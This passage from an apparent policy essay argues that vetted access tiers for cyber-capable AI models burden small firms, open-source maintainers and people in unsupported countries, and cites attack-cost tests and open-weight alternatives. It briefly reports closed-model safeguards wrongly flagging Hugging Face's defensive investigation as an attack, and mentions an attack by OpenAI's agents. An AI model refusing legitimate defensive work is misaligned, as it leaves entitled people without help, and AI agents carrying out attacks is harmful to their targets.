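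Customer reviews can't replace vetting for access to AI models, because an attacker who hires someone to break into a bank will be as satisfied with good work as a company that hires a security tester.

### Who bears the cost

The monthly cost *c* in the formula is a total, and legitimate users do not share it equally. Applying for access takes a similar amount of work for a large bank and a small firm. Suppose the paperwork and required security controls cost $10,000. That is about $133 per person for a team of 75 and $5,000 per person for a team of two. The small firm is also less likely to meet conditions such as Anthropic's minimum number of certified testers, and may spend the money without getting access.

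| Who | Main obstacle | Who else loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent researchers | The highest tiers are for organisations | Users of the software they would have examined |
| Small firms | Fixed costs, and few credentials in the firm's name | Small clients who cannot afford a large firm |
| Volunteers who maintain open-source software | No employer, budget or security team | Everyone who uses their software |
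| People in unsupported countries | Developers do not accept their applications | Patients and customers of the systems they protect |

These people lose access for reasons other than a mistake about their intentions, so they are in addition to the legitimate applicants whom developers wrongly reject.

Volunteers who maintain open-source software can benefit from a restricted model without using it. The researcher who found the PHP flaws had access and helped the maintainers repair them. But other people's access also means more work for maintainers, who have to check and fix each reported problem. Maintainers without access have to keep up with researchers who can find flaws faster than before, and they can't use the model to test their repairs.

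Repairs to widely used software also protect many people who are not approved users. When Mozilla fixed Firefox, everyone who installed the update was safer, including people who could never have got access to Mythos. But nobody at Mozilla or Microsoft will look for flaws in software that only one organisation uses, such as a small-town clinic's own booking system. The clinic has to qualify for access, hire someone who has it, or use a weaker model. When attackers get an equivalent model, the clinic may be less prepared than a large hospital that has spent five months on repairs.

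Even a well-known technology company can lack access when it needs it. While Hugging Face was investigating the attack by OpenAI's agents, safeguards on closed models misclassified its work as an attack, so it used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit such models, arguing partly that defenders need tools as good as the attackers'. Some signatories also had a commercial interest. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that people run these models on.

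Price gives defenders another reason to use open-weight models. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. With DeepSeek, a small firm could run many tests for the price of one on a closed model, though it might need more attempts to get the same result.

People in countries that OpenAI and Anthropic do not support have the fewest alternatives. They cannot improve their chances of getting access by buying a security key, passing an examination or finding a better employer. Yet hospitals in these countries run much of the same software as those elsewhere, and criminals can attack them from anywhere. In June 2026 the US government's order to Anthropic excluded foreign nationals even in countries where the company did business.

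The open-weight models that let attackers avoid vetting are also the best tools available to these defenders. If a government managed to ban them, access tiers would be more effective, because attackers would have to wait longer for an equivalent to the restricted models. The tiers would also do more harm, because the people developers turn away would have to wait just as long.
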